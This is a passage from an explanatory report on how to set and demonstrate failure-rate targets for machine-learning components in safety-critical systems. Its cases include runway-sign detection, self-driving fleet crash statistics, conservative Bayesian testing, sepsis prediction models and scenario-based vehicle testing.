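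A developer could also use a different formula for each condition. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, relates the error rate in single frames to the rate of hazardous sequences through a "linking expression" that can vary with the conditions. For the runway camera, the developer might use the binomial formula in uniform daylight but assume that all twelve images fail together in low sun.

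It is easy to check whether misses cluster in recorded approaches by counting how often one miss follows another. If the network misses 10 per cent of all images but 80 per cent of those that come straight after a miss (invented figures), the binomial formula does not apply. EASA recommends a similar check for duplicated equipment, to confirm that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. It also notes that generalisation errors are averages, and wants applicants to look for regions of the operating domain where errors are concentrated.

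### Why false alarms need their own target

All of Pai's requirements concern images that contain a sign. Pai assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one, and acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic. The requirements would not rule out a detector that marked every part of every image as a No Entry sign, because it would never miss one.

A rate that is tolerable for misses can be far too high for false alarms, because false alarms have many more chances to occur. The aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight, but the camera runs the whole time. Suppose taxiing takes 20 minutes, enough for about a thousand groups of twelve images, and the network reports a sign that isn't there in 10 per cent of images, independently. Six or more false reports would then occur in about 5 groups out of 10,000, and the crew would get a false alert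 roughly every second flight. The limit of one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours amounts to one in 250 four-hour flights. Meeting it would require a false-positive rate of at most about 4 per cent per image, even if the whole allowance went to false alarms.

False alarms can persist too. Motro and Ghosh expect most false alarms in driving to come from stationary features of a place, seen from a certain angle. At an airport, an advertising board that looks like a No Entry sign could set off the alert on every flight that passes it.

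The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the system does with them. An unnecessary warning briefly distracts the crew, but a crew that gets one every second flight may start to ignore all warnings. *Runway Sign Classifier* also describes a version whose output can trigger automatic braking, where a falsely detected sign could stop the aircraft in front of other traffic.

The developer can trade one type of error for the other. If the component required seven detections instead of six, false alerts in the example above would fall by about 90%, but the highest permitted miss rate per image would drop from 0.124 to about 0.083. If only one type of error had a target, a developer could meet it by making the other worse.

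### Outputs that are not simply right or wrong

Many learned components output a number, such as a distance, an angle or a dose. These outputs are rarely exactly right, so the developer has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. An average error is not enough, because systems with the same average can make very different errors. Suppose that two systems estimate how far a helicopter is from the centreline of a runway, and both have an average error of 1 metre. One is always wrong by 1 metre, while the other is wrong by half a metre 99 per cent of the time and by 50.5 metres otherwise.

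In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes a metric called the exceedance rate, which is the share of outputs whose error is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 5 metres, the rate is zero for the first system and 1 per cent for the second. Each output is then either acceptable or not, so the earlier formula for failure probability applies again, as does Hoeffding's inequality.

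The threshold must come from the hazard analysis, and it may vary within a single flight. An error of 5 metres could be harmless several kilometres from the runway but dangerous just before touchdown. Dalla Corte proposes three requirements: one on a global metric, one on a local metric and one on operational tolerance. He applies the process to a system that helps a helicopter line up with a runway. A local requirement is useful because errors can be large in one part of the operating domain even when the overall figure is good.

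The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. A car will brake late if it overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 metres, and early if it underestimates the distance by the same amount. These errors need separate limits, for the same reason that misses and false alarms do.

Errors that are acceptable one at a time can also be dangerous in sequence. *The missing link* gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it miscalculates that vehicle's speed and turns left across its path. Suppose the system places the oncoming vehicle half a metre too near in one image and half a metre too far away a tenth of a second later. Both positions would pass a tolerance of 1 metre, but a speed calculated from them would be 10 metres per second too low. Averaging over more images reduces errors that vary at random between images, but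 not an error that all the images share. The developer therefore needs to limit the error in speed as well as in position, and to test the speed error on continuous recordings.

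## How much testing a claim about failure rates needs

The runway-sign component may miss no more than one sign in 5,000, and the evidence for this must come from complete approaches. If the component never misses a sign over a long enough run of recorded approaches, the result supports the claim. A short calculation gives the required length of the run.

### The failure-free test

If the component misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting through n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants n to be large enough that a component with a worse rate than p would almost certainly have failed by then. By convention, "almost certainly" means 95 per cent of the time, so

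(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses on no more than one approach in 5,000, the developer therefore needs about 15,000 approaches without a miss. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the developer needs about 23,000. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same multiples for software in general, counted in demands or hours of operation.

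The 95 per cent figure means that a component missing more than one sign in 5,000 would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular component is good enough, which also depends on how good it was likely to be before testing.

The test can also fail systems that meet the target. A component that misses exactly one sign in 5,000, the target rate, has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one that is ten times better still fails about a quarter of the time. A developer can plan for this by deciding in advance to run a longer test that allows one failure in about 4.7/p trials, or two in about 6.3/p.

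Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour, for which the formula gives three billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft would need about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10⁷ hours in its working life, so the test would take the working lives of 300 such fleets.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, did the sum for self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse takes

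3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes only about four million miles.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths involving the cars, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect. Showing that a car 20 per cent safer than human drivers is safer would take about five billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 43. That gap is just wide enough to be statistically significant, so a test of that length would fail to detect the improvement about half the time by chance. Kalra and Paddock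 concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

### The 1993 argument about ultra-high reliability

The difficulty is older than self-driving cars and applies to ordinary software as well. Littlewood and Strigini made the general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and went back over its steps in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Society uses computers for tasks in which failure has severe consequences, so these systems have to be highly dependable. Littlewood and Strigini hold that engineers should assess risk quantitatively, which means that each requirement must be a number and somebody must show rigorously that the system meets it. Suppliers of software for the most critical roles do not usually provide such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini argue that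 suppliers often could not, because no kind of evidence available before operation can support a claim close to the required number.

They considered four kinds: testing the finished program, extrapolating from its improvement during development, combining redundant versions, and citing good engineering practice. In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through the first three with numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

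Testing the finished program would take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run it in a tenth of a second, testing a single copy would take a little over a year. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is hardly any idle time to skip.

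Programs improve as programmers remove faults, so evaluators can extrapolate their failure rates, but reaching a very low rate can still take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six faults reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 removals. But each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, and at ten inputs a second, finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

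Disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over from a self-driving car or the car hands back control, are far more frequent than crashes, and their rate tends to fall as the software matures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept this trend as a planning tool but warn against basing safety claims on it. A driver who has come to trust the car intervenes less and may overlook a danger that the car has also missed, so the rate can fall while the risk rises. A downward trend also does not guarantee that the latest update, which is the one that will carry passengers, was an improvement.

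Redundancy could get around this problem if the redundant versions fail independently. Three teams might write the same program separately, with the system following the majority. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and no one has to measure a failure rate below one in a million. Without independence, the system's failure probability for the hour could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

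Testing also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose that each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and that two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A century of testing would probably still produce no joint failure. Experiments can expose dependence in less reliable software. In one cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. The runway camera's twelve images raise the same question of independence on a smaller scale, but there the failures are frequent enough to count.

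Good engineering practice, the fourth kind of evidence, makes dangerous faults less likely but doesn't yield a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all four kinds supports stronger claims, but that these often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. They say a regulator must then approve the system with limited confidence, refuse it, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least for the early years of operation. They regard setting a lower requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to pretending that the technical evidence shows more than it does.

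Anyone who defends aviation's present method has to reject the premise that a numerical requirement needs a numerical demonstration. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that some people were defending the method with Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, reasoning that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, certification without such a demonstration must have been right. Other engineers objected to assigning any probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a dispute over which practices give better assurance is a dispute about how often accidents will follow, and so about probabilities. This seems right, but it does not supply the missing numbers. They also complained that even after decades of formal verification, nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

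They also say that their paper set no fixed limit, although later authors often credit it with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers have lowered it, since engineers can now run very large numbers of tests on an emulated system. At that scale, the main doubt is whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the test oracle, the program that marks the answers, notices every wrong one, rather than whether there are enough tests. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one proposed for its successor design needed 10⁻⁹.

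### Counting what was known beforehand

The failure-free test does not account for what an assessor already knows, so a carefully designed car needs the same 275 million miles as any other. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include that knowledge in a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the failure rate, and then update it with the test results. Unlike in the failure-free test, "95 per cent confidence" then means a 95 per cent probability that the rate is low enough.

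Nobody knows enough to specify a complete prior distribution. A statistician can choose a convenient curve, but its shape adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and when the tests produce few or no failures, these assumptions largely determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then searches all the distributions consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

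Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars. Their assessor holds a belief with probability θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than some less demanding limit p. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula describes an assessor who considers only two possible cars. One just meets the goal ε and has probability θ. The other is slightly worse than p and has probability 1 − θ. This is the least favourable distribution because a car better than ε would be more likely to produce the clean record, which would strengthen the claim, and a car much worse than p would be easier to rule out.

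In the paper's example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundred times lower. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is about 0.75 and the requirement is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ = 0.1, the logarithm is about 5.1 and the requirement is 476 million miles. An assessor who thinks the goal is equally likely to be met or missed (θ = 0.5) needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the figure Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior belief.

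The saving is smaller than it looks, because most of the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior belief. The assessor with θ = 0.9 was already at least 90 per cent confident that the car was no worse than a human driver, and 69 million miles raised this to 95 per cent. With θ = 0.95, the formula requires no driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

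The method is easier to apply when the targets are more modest. For a vehicle in a restricted industrial or agricultural setting, Zhao and colleagues consider a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the ordinary test.

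They also warn that "conservative" has no fixed meaning. The distribution least favourable to a claim about the limit p differs from the one that gives the worst average failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that is too optimistic.

### What could justify 90 per cent

Holding this belief means being 90% confident that the car will kill no more than one person in about nine billion miles. Nobody can check this by driving, because a failure-free test at that rate would take 27.5 billion miles. The evidence has to come from how the car is built and how similar cars have performed.

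Zhao and colleagues suggest a design in which a separate safety system, simple enough to verify by conventional methods, stops the car when the learned components go wrong. Engineers could then ask how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures would add some support.

This reasoning has worked best for very simple systems. A reactor protection system may be small enough to contain no faults, and careful verification can provide evidence that it has none. A car that relies on learned components to recognise pedestrians will certainly get some inputs wrong. The simple safety system would have to catch nearly every dangerous error, including cases where no sensor reports a pedestrian. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be on a fast road. Littlewood and Strigini complained that there is hardly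 any record of comparable systems, and Zhao and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to support beliefs strong enough for the desired claims. A strong justification would therefore reduce the testing needed to their figure of 69 million miles, but 476 million is the safer planning figure for a developer without one.

### What one death does to the claim

Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death, the assessor has accepted the claim, and then the car kills someone. The manufacturer finds no fault in the design, puts the death down to bad luck and asks to continue.

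For this case the theorem needs one more number, a floor below which the death rate cannot go, because tyres and engines fail even if the software is perfect. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After one death, the least favourable distribution places the 90 per cent belief at this floor instead of at the goal ε. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so under this distribution the death is overwhelming evidence that the car is worse than a human driver. The guaranteed confidence drops from 95 per cent to about two in a million, and restoring it takes about 1.56 billion miles in total, more than twenty times the original requirement.

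Some of this severity comes from the floor. If the assessor could justify a floor of 10⁻¹², the total would be about 920 million miles. If the whole 90 per cent belief were that the car is exactly a hundred times safer, the confidence after the death would be about 15 per cent and the total about 500 million miles. The ordinary test with one permitted failure needs 435 million, so under each of these assumptions a single death removes the advantage of the strong prior. This is because someone who was nearly sure that the car would kill once in nine billion miles, and sees it kill in the first 70 million, has grounds to doubt whatever made them so sure.

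A manufacturer who relies on a strong prior is therefore taking a risk. The claim needs little testing if no failures occur, but far more after a failure. Zhao and colleagues find the same for stricter claims. With one death, showing a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile takes 3.9 billion miles by their method, and about one billion with the mathematically convenient priors that other statisticians use.

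### When the tests are not independent

All these figures assume that each trial is an independent draw. Ladkin lists three conditions for this: the inputs must occur as often as they will in future use, the program's response must not depend on what happened earlier, and the testers must notice every failure. A reactor protection system comes close to meeting them because it returns to the same starting state after each demand. Other systems can violate them without anyone knowing. Ladkin describes software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a satellite-positioning jammer, although its developer had assured them that it did not depend on satellite positioning.

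Correlated trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the runway test has to count approaches rather than images. In road tests, a thousand trips along the same sunny street may provide little evidence about a trip in fog.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns: the probability x that a trial fails, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and when λ = 1 the first trial decides all the others. In that case, a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 is as likely to pass a million tests as it is to pass one. A record of a million passes could also come from a test set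 that happens to be easy, or from a test oracle that overlooks failures.

The assessor with a 90 per cent prior needed 69 million death-free miles. If that assessor also sees a 3 per cent chance that the miles are linked in this way, the requirement under the model rises to about 130 million. At 5 per cent, no number of death-free miles is enough, because the assessor's confidence can never exceed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or just under 95 per cent.

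Confidence in a claim can even fall after a very long run without failures. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 75 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim one in 10,000. Early successes raise confidence in the claim because they would be less likely if the system failed independently at a worse rate. But even the good system should fail eventually, so as the successes run into the hundreds of thousands, the most likely explanation becomes a fault in the test. An isolated failure would then raise confidence, because it shows that the test can produce a failure and that the next trial can still succeed. If the system could be entirely free of faults, as with the reactor protection system, an endless run of successes is not suspicious, and confidence levels off at a ceiling that further testing of the same kind cannot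 raise.

Evidence that the trials really differ from one another, and that the oracle (the method for judging whether each trial passed) works, would raise confidence in the claimed failure rate. A regulator shown a very long record without failures should ask for this evidence before asking for more testing.

### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. That project is now the company Waymo, which says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reported that month that they were adding more than four million miles a week. It compares their crashes on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas with those of human drivers in the same places.

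| Worst outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Three crashes is a small number, but the upper end of its 95 per cent range is about nine, still far below 58. Kalra and Paddock correctly expected that injury rates could be measured this way.

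At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95 per cent standard, and a fleet with one death could not rule out a rate 60 per cent above the human one. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them as a separate category. It argues that the rate should be low because its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. It also simulated its cars in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They avoided every crash when they replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when they replaced the other driver. This evidence makes a lower death rate likely, but it covers only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have.

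The counts also become small when Waymo divides them by type of crash. Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end collisions compared with 169 for human drivers, a much smaller improvement. An airbag deployed in 19 secondary crashes, where one collision leads to another, compared with an expected 30, but that difference was not statistically significant.

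An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. The study used data up to the end of 2024, which contained no fatal crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher.

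### How the human benchmark is built, and what critics dispute

There is no ready-made human crash rate to compare with that of driverless cars. Driverless-car companies must report every crash involving an injury or an airbag deployment to the federal government, and for years they also had to report any contact, however slight. But people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo's benchmark uses police records and official mileage for passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes.

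That last step is an estimate from national data, but Waymo would still have an advantage without it. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries do not include this correction.

The unit of counting can mislead as well. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's fleet normally contributes one vehicle to each crash, so its crash rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

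Teoh and colleagues dealt with the reporting problem differently. They reduced 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents and removed those that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from each remaining description whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Only 22 per cent met this test, including doubtful cases. They call the judgement subjective and the method unsustainable as the fleets grow. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak result for San Francisco might be due to differences in what counts as reportable, not in driving. Waymo's own figures, which concern injuries and do not depend on this judgement, show a 90 per cent reduction there.

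Streetsblog USA's main complaint is that human drivers are far too low a standard. The benchmark is the average driver, so it cannot show that a car matches the competent and careful driver described in the new UN rules. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be useful but says that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their rate can't be calculated. Insurance data partly address the complaint. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment and lower claim rates than older cars. Compared with all human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer claims, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

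Independence from the company is harder to obtain. Teoh and colleagues took their crash reports from the government but had to use Waymo's own figures for distance, since no national rule requires companies to publish them. Most competitors release little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's view that this patchwork of data makes accurate comparison difficult. The favourable results therefore apply only to Waymo's cars on the streets where it has chosen to operate.

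A licensing authority has to approve a particular release, but Waymo adds up the miles of all its software releases, and the calculations in this section assume an unchanged system. If a release stays in service for ten weeks at four million miles a week, human drivers covering the same distance would be expected to have about 150 injury crashes, eight of them with a serious injury or death, and, at the national average rate, fewer than 0.5 deaths. A few weeks of driving can therefore show that a new release has not become much worse at avoiding injuries. But Waymo will replace the release long before it has driven enough to show anything about deaths, so the authority would have to accept evidence from earlier versions to judge that risk. All of this evidence also arrives after the cars are on the road without drivers. Waymo itself bases the decision to release on a safety case and uses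 the crash data to check that judgement afterwards.

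## Whether test results carry over to real use

Waymo's crash record comes from the streets where its cars operate, so it measures real use directly. An authority that decides before release has no such record and relies on selected images, archived scans, track tests and simulations. The failure rate in that selection may differ from the rate in service.

Representativeness is how closely the test cases match, in kind and frequency, what the system will meet in use. A larger sample does not make a test more representative. Suppose the developer of the earlier sign detector, which missed 1 per cent of signs on dry days and 20 per cent on wet ones, tests it on a million images from the airport where 5 per cent of encounters are wet. The measured miss rate will be 1.95 per cent, with a margin of error of only 0.03 percentage points, but the true rate at the airport where 30 per cent are wet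 is 6.7 per cent. Another million images from the drier airport would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 1.95 per cent. A random thousand from the wetter airport would estimate its rate to within about 1.6 points.

### Leaked data and wrong labels

A test set can overstate a model's performance even when its data come from the setting where the system will be used. One cause is data leakage, which happens when information from the test set reaches the training process, or when the inputs contain information that the system would not have in use. If a developer sorts video frames at random into training and test sets, frames a tenth of a second apart end up in both, and the network can score well by memorising particular signs. Keeping all the frames from each approach in the same set prevents this, and splitting by airport also shows whether the network works at airports that were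 not in its training data.

Medical images raise the same problem, because one brain scan yields many slices. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, recommends splitting the data by participant in advance. It cites a 2025 survey of 44 studies, only 15.9 per cent of which reported testing on outside data. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points after proper validation.

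A test score measures agreement with the reference labels, the answers that testers treat as correct. People who label runway images by eye will probably overlook some signs hidden by glare, and if the network misses the same signs, the score won't count them as errors. Wrong labels can also lower a good model's score. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* describes a test of a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs, on scans from 5,042 patients at a London hospital trust. The program performed well and found 11 cases that were missing from the original reports, which would have counted as false alarms if the evaluator had treated those reports as correct.

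### A sepsis model outside its developer's hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients and sites that its developer did not use. A well-known case involves sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and needs early treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

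The usual measure for a sepsis prediction model is the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an external validation at a large academic hospital found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

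In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital system can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Both versions scored patients every 15 minutes, and the researchers then checked the scores against which patients had met a standard definition of sepsis. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but its results still varied from site to site.

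| Health system | AUROC of the new version | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's sepsis alert threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60 per cent of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Wong and colleagues therefore advise each institution to run its own validation. They followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. This removed between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the results do not apply to those patients.

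Wong and colleagues suggest that the old version may have done poorly partly because its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can score well but alert the doctor too late to be of much use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, looked for this effect in the new version. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, another sign that doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUROC did not fall when they left out predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures.

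A model's measured performance depends on how the test defines a case and what it counts. In one study, the same scores for the same 198,494 hospital visits gave an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version of a sepsis model scored 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction did, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A developer who could choose the definition and the unit after seeing the results could pick whichever made the model look best, so an assessor should insist on fixing both beforehand.

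### How well authorised devices were tested

An overall result can hide poor performance in one group, as with the mammogram program and dense breast tissue, but public records seldom give results by group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's published information on 903 devices. This information mentioned a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56 per cent), stated that there had been none for 218, and did not address the matter for the other 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used past records, 41 followed new patients without randomisation, 12 were randomised trials, and the rest had no stated design. Only 29 per cent of the studies gave information by sex, and 23 per cent by age.

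Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 30 per cent had a reported clinical study, compared with 57 per cent of the devices still available. Two-thirds of the recalled products included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so these figures do not show that better studies would have prevented the recalls.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter criterion to a later list. They found registered trials for 34 of 1,357 devices, and only three of these trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Nine reported any results by subgroup. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would miss trials that makers had not listed there. Software that measures a tumour may need a good accuracy study more than a survival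 trial. But the lack of subgroup results is harder to excuse, and it extends to published research. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of radiology products gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for that group.

A device can work well even when evidence is missing, as the program for finding blood clots showed, but authorisation does not guarantee that it will. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports on one product in routine use, whose output disagreed completely with radiologists' checked reports in 52 per cent of cases and partly in another 32 per cent.

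### Scenario tests for vehicles

Most driving is uneventful, so testers of automated cars often make their tests unrepresentative on purpose. They build scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. A functional scenario describes the event in words. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a tester can run it.

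Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a test of this kind in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which an outside body could carry out without access to the car's software. In *Part II* (2026), they apply it to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. For cut-ins, they took realistic gaps and speeds from 11,701 recorded examples, sorted the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, and chose more of the difficult ones. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of the cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk. It passed only 6 of the 14 skills tested.

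Liu and colleagues chose enough test cases for a stated confidence of 95 per cent, but this figure assumes a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero. An assessor cannot assume this about a learned component without evidence.

Passing a list of scenarios also gives no failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call for a statistical basis that would supply one. Strigini, who made the 1993 argument about ultra-high reliability with Littlewood, is among the authors. They say that present practice cannot establish when to stop testing, how much risk remains, or whether the tests find the failures that matter most. They propose to measure the probability of failure in a randomly chosen real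 scenario:

θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

Here θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type i, and Opᵢ is the share of real driving scenarios of that type.

An invented example shows why it matters how often each type of scenario occurs on the road. A tester can run 10,000 tests, and there are 100 types of scenario. One rare type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios on the road, and the car has a fault that makes it fail in 5 per cent of them. If the tests were drawn at random from ordinary driving, about one would be of this type, and the chance of exposing the fault would be about 5 per cent. Running 100 tests of every type would almost certainly expose it. The car also has a second fault, which makes it fail once in 1,000 scenarios of a type that makes up half of all driving. Random tests would almost certainly reveal this fault, but 100 tests of that type would do so less than 10 per cent of the time.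 The common fault causes a hundred times as many failures on the road as the rare fault, yet running 100 tests of every type would probably find only the rare fault.

### Recovering the real rate from hard cases

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on hard cases and still estimate the rate in real traffic. Each result gets a weight:

weight = frequency of the case in real traffic ÷ frequency of the case in the tests

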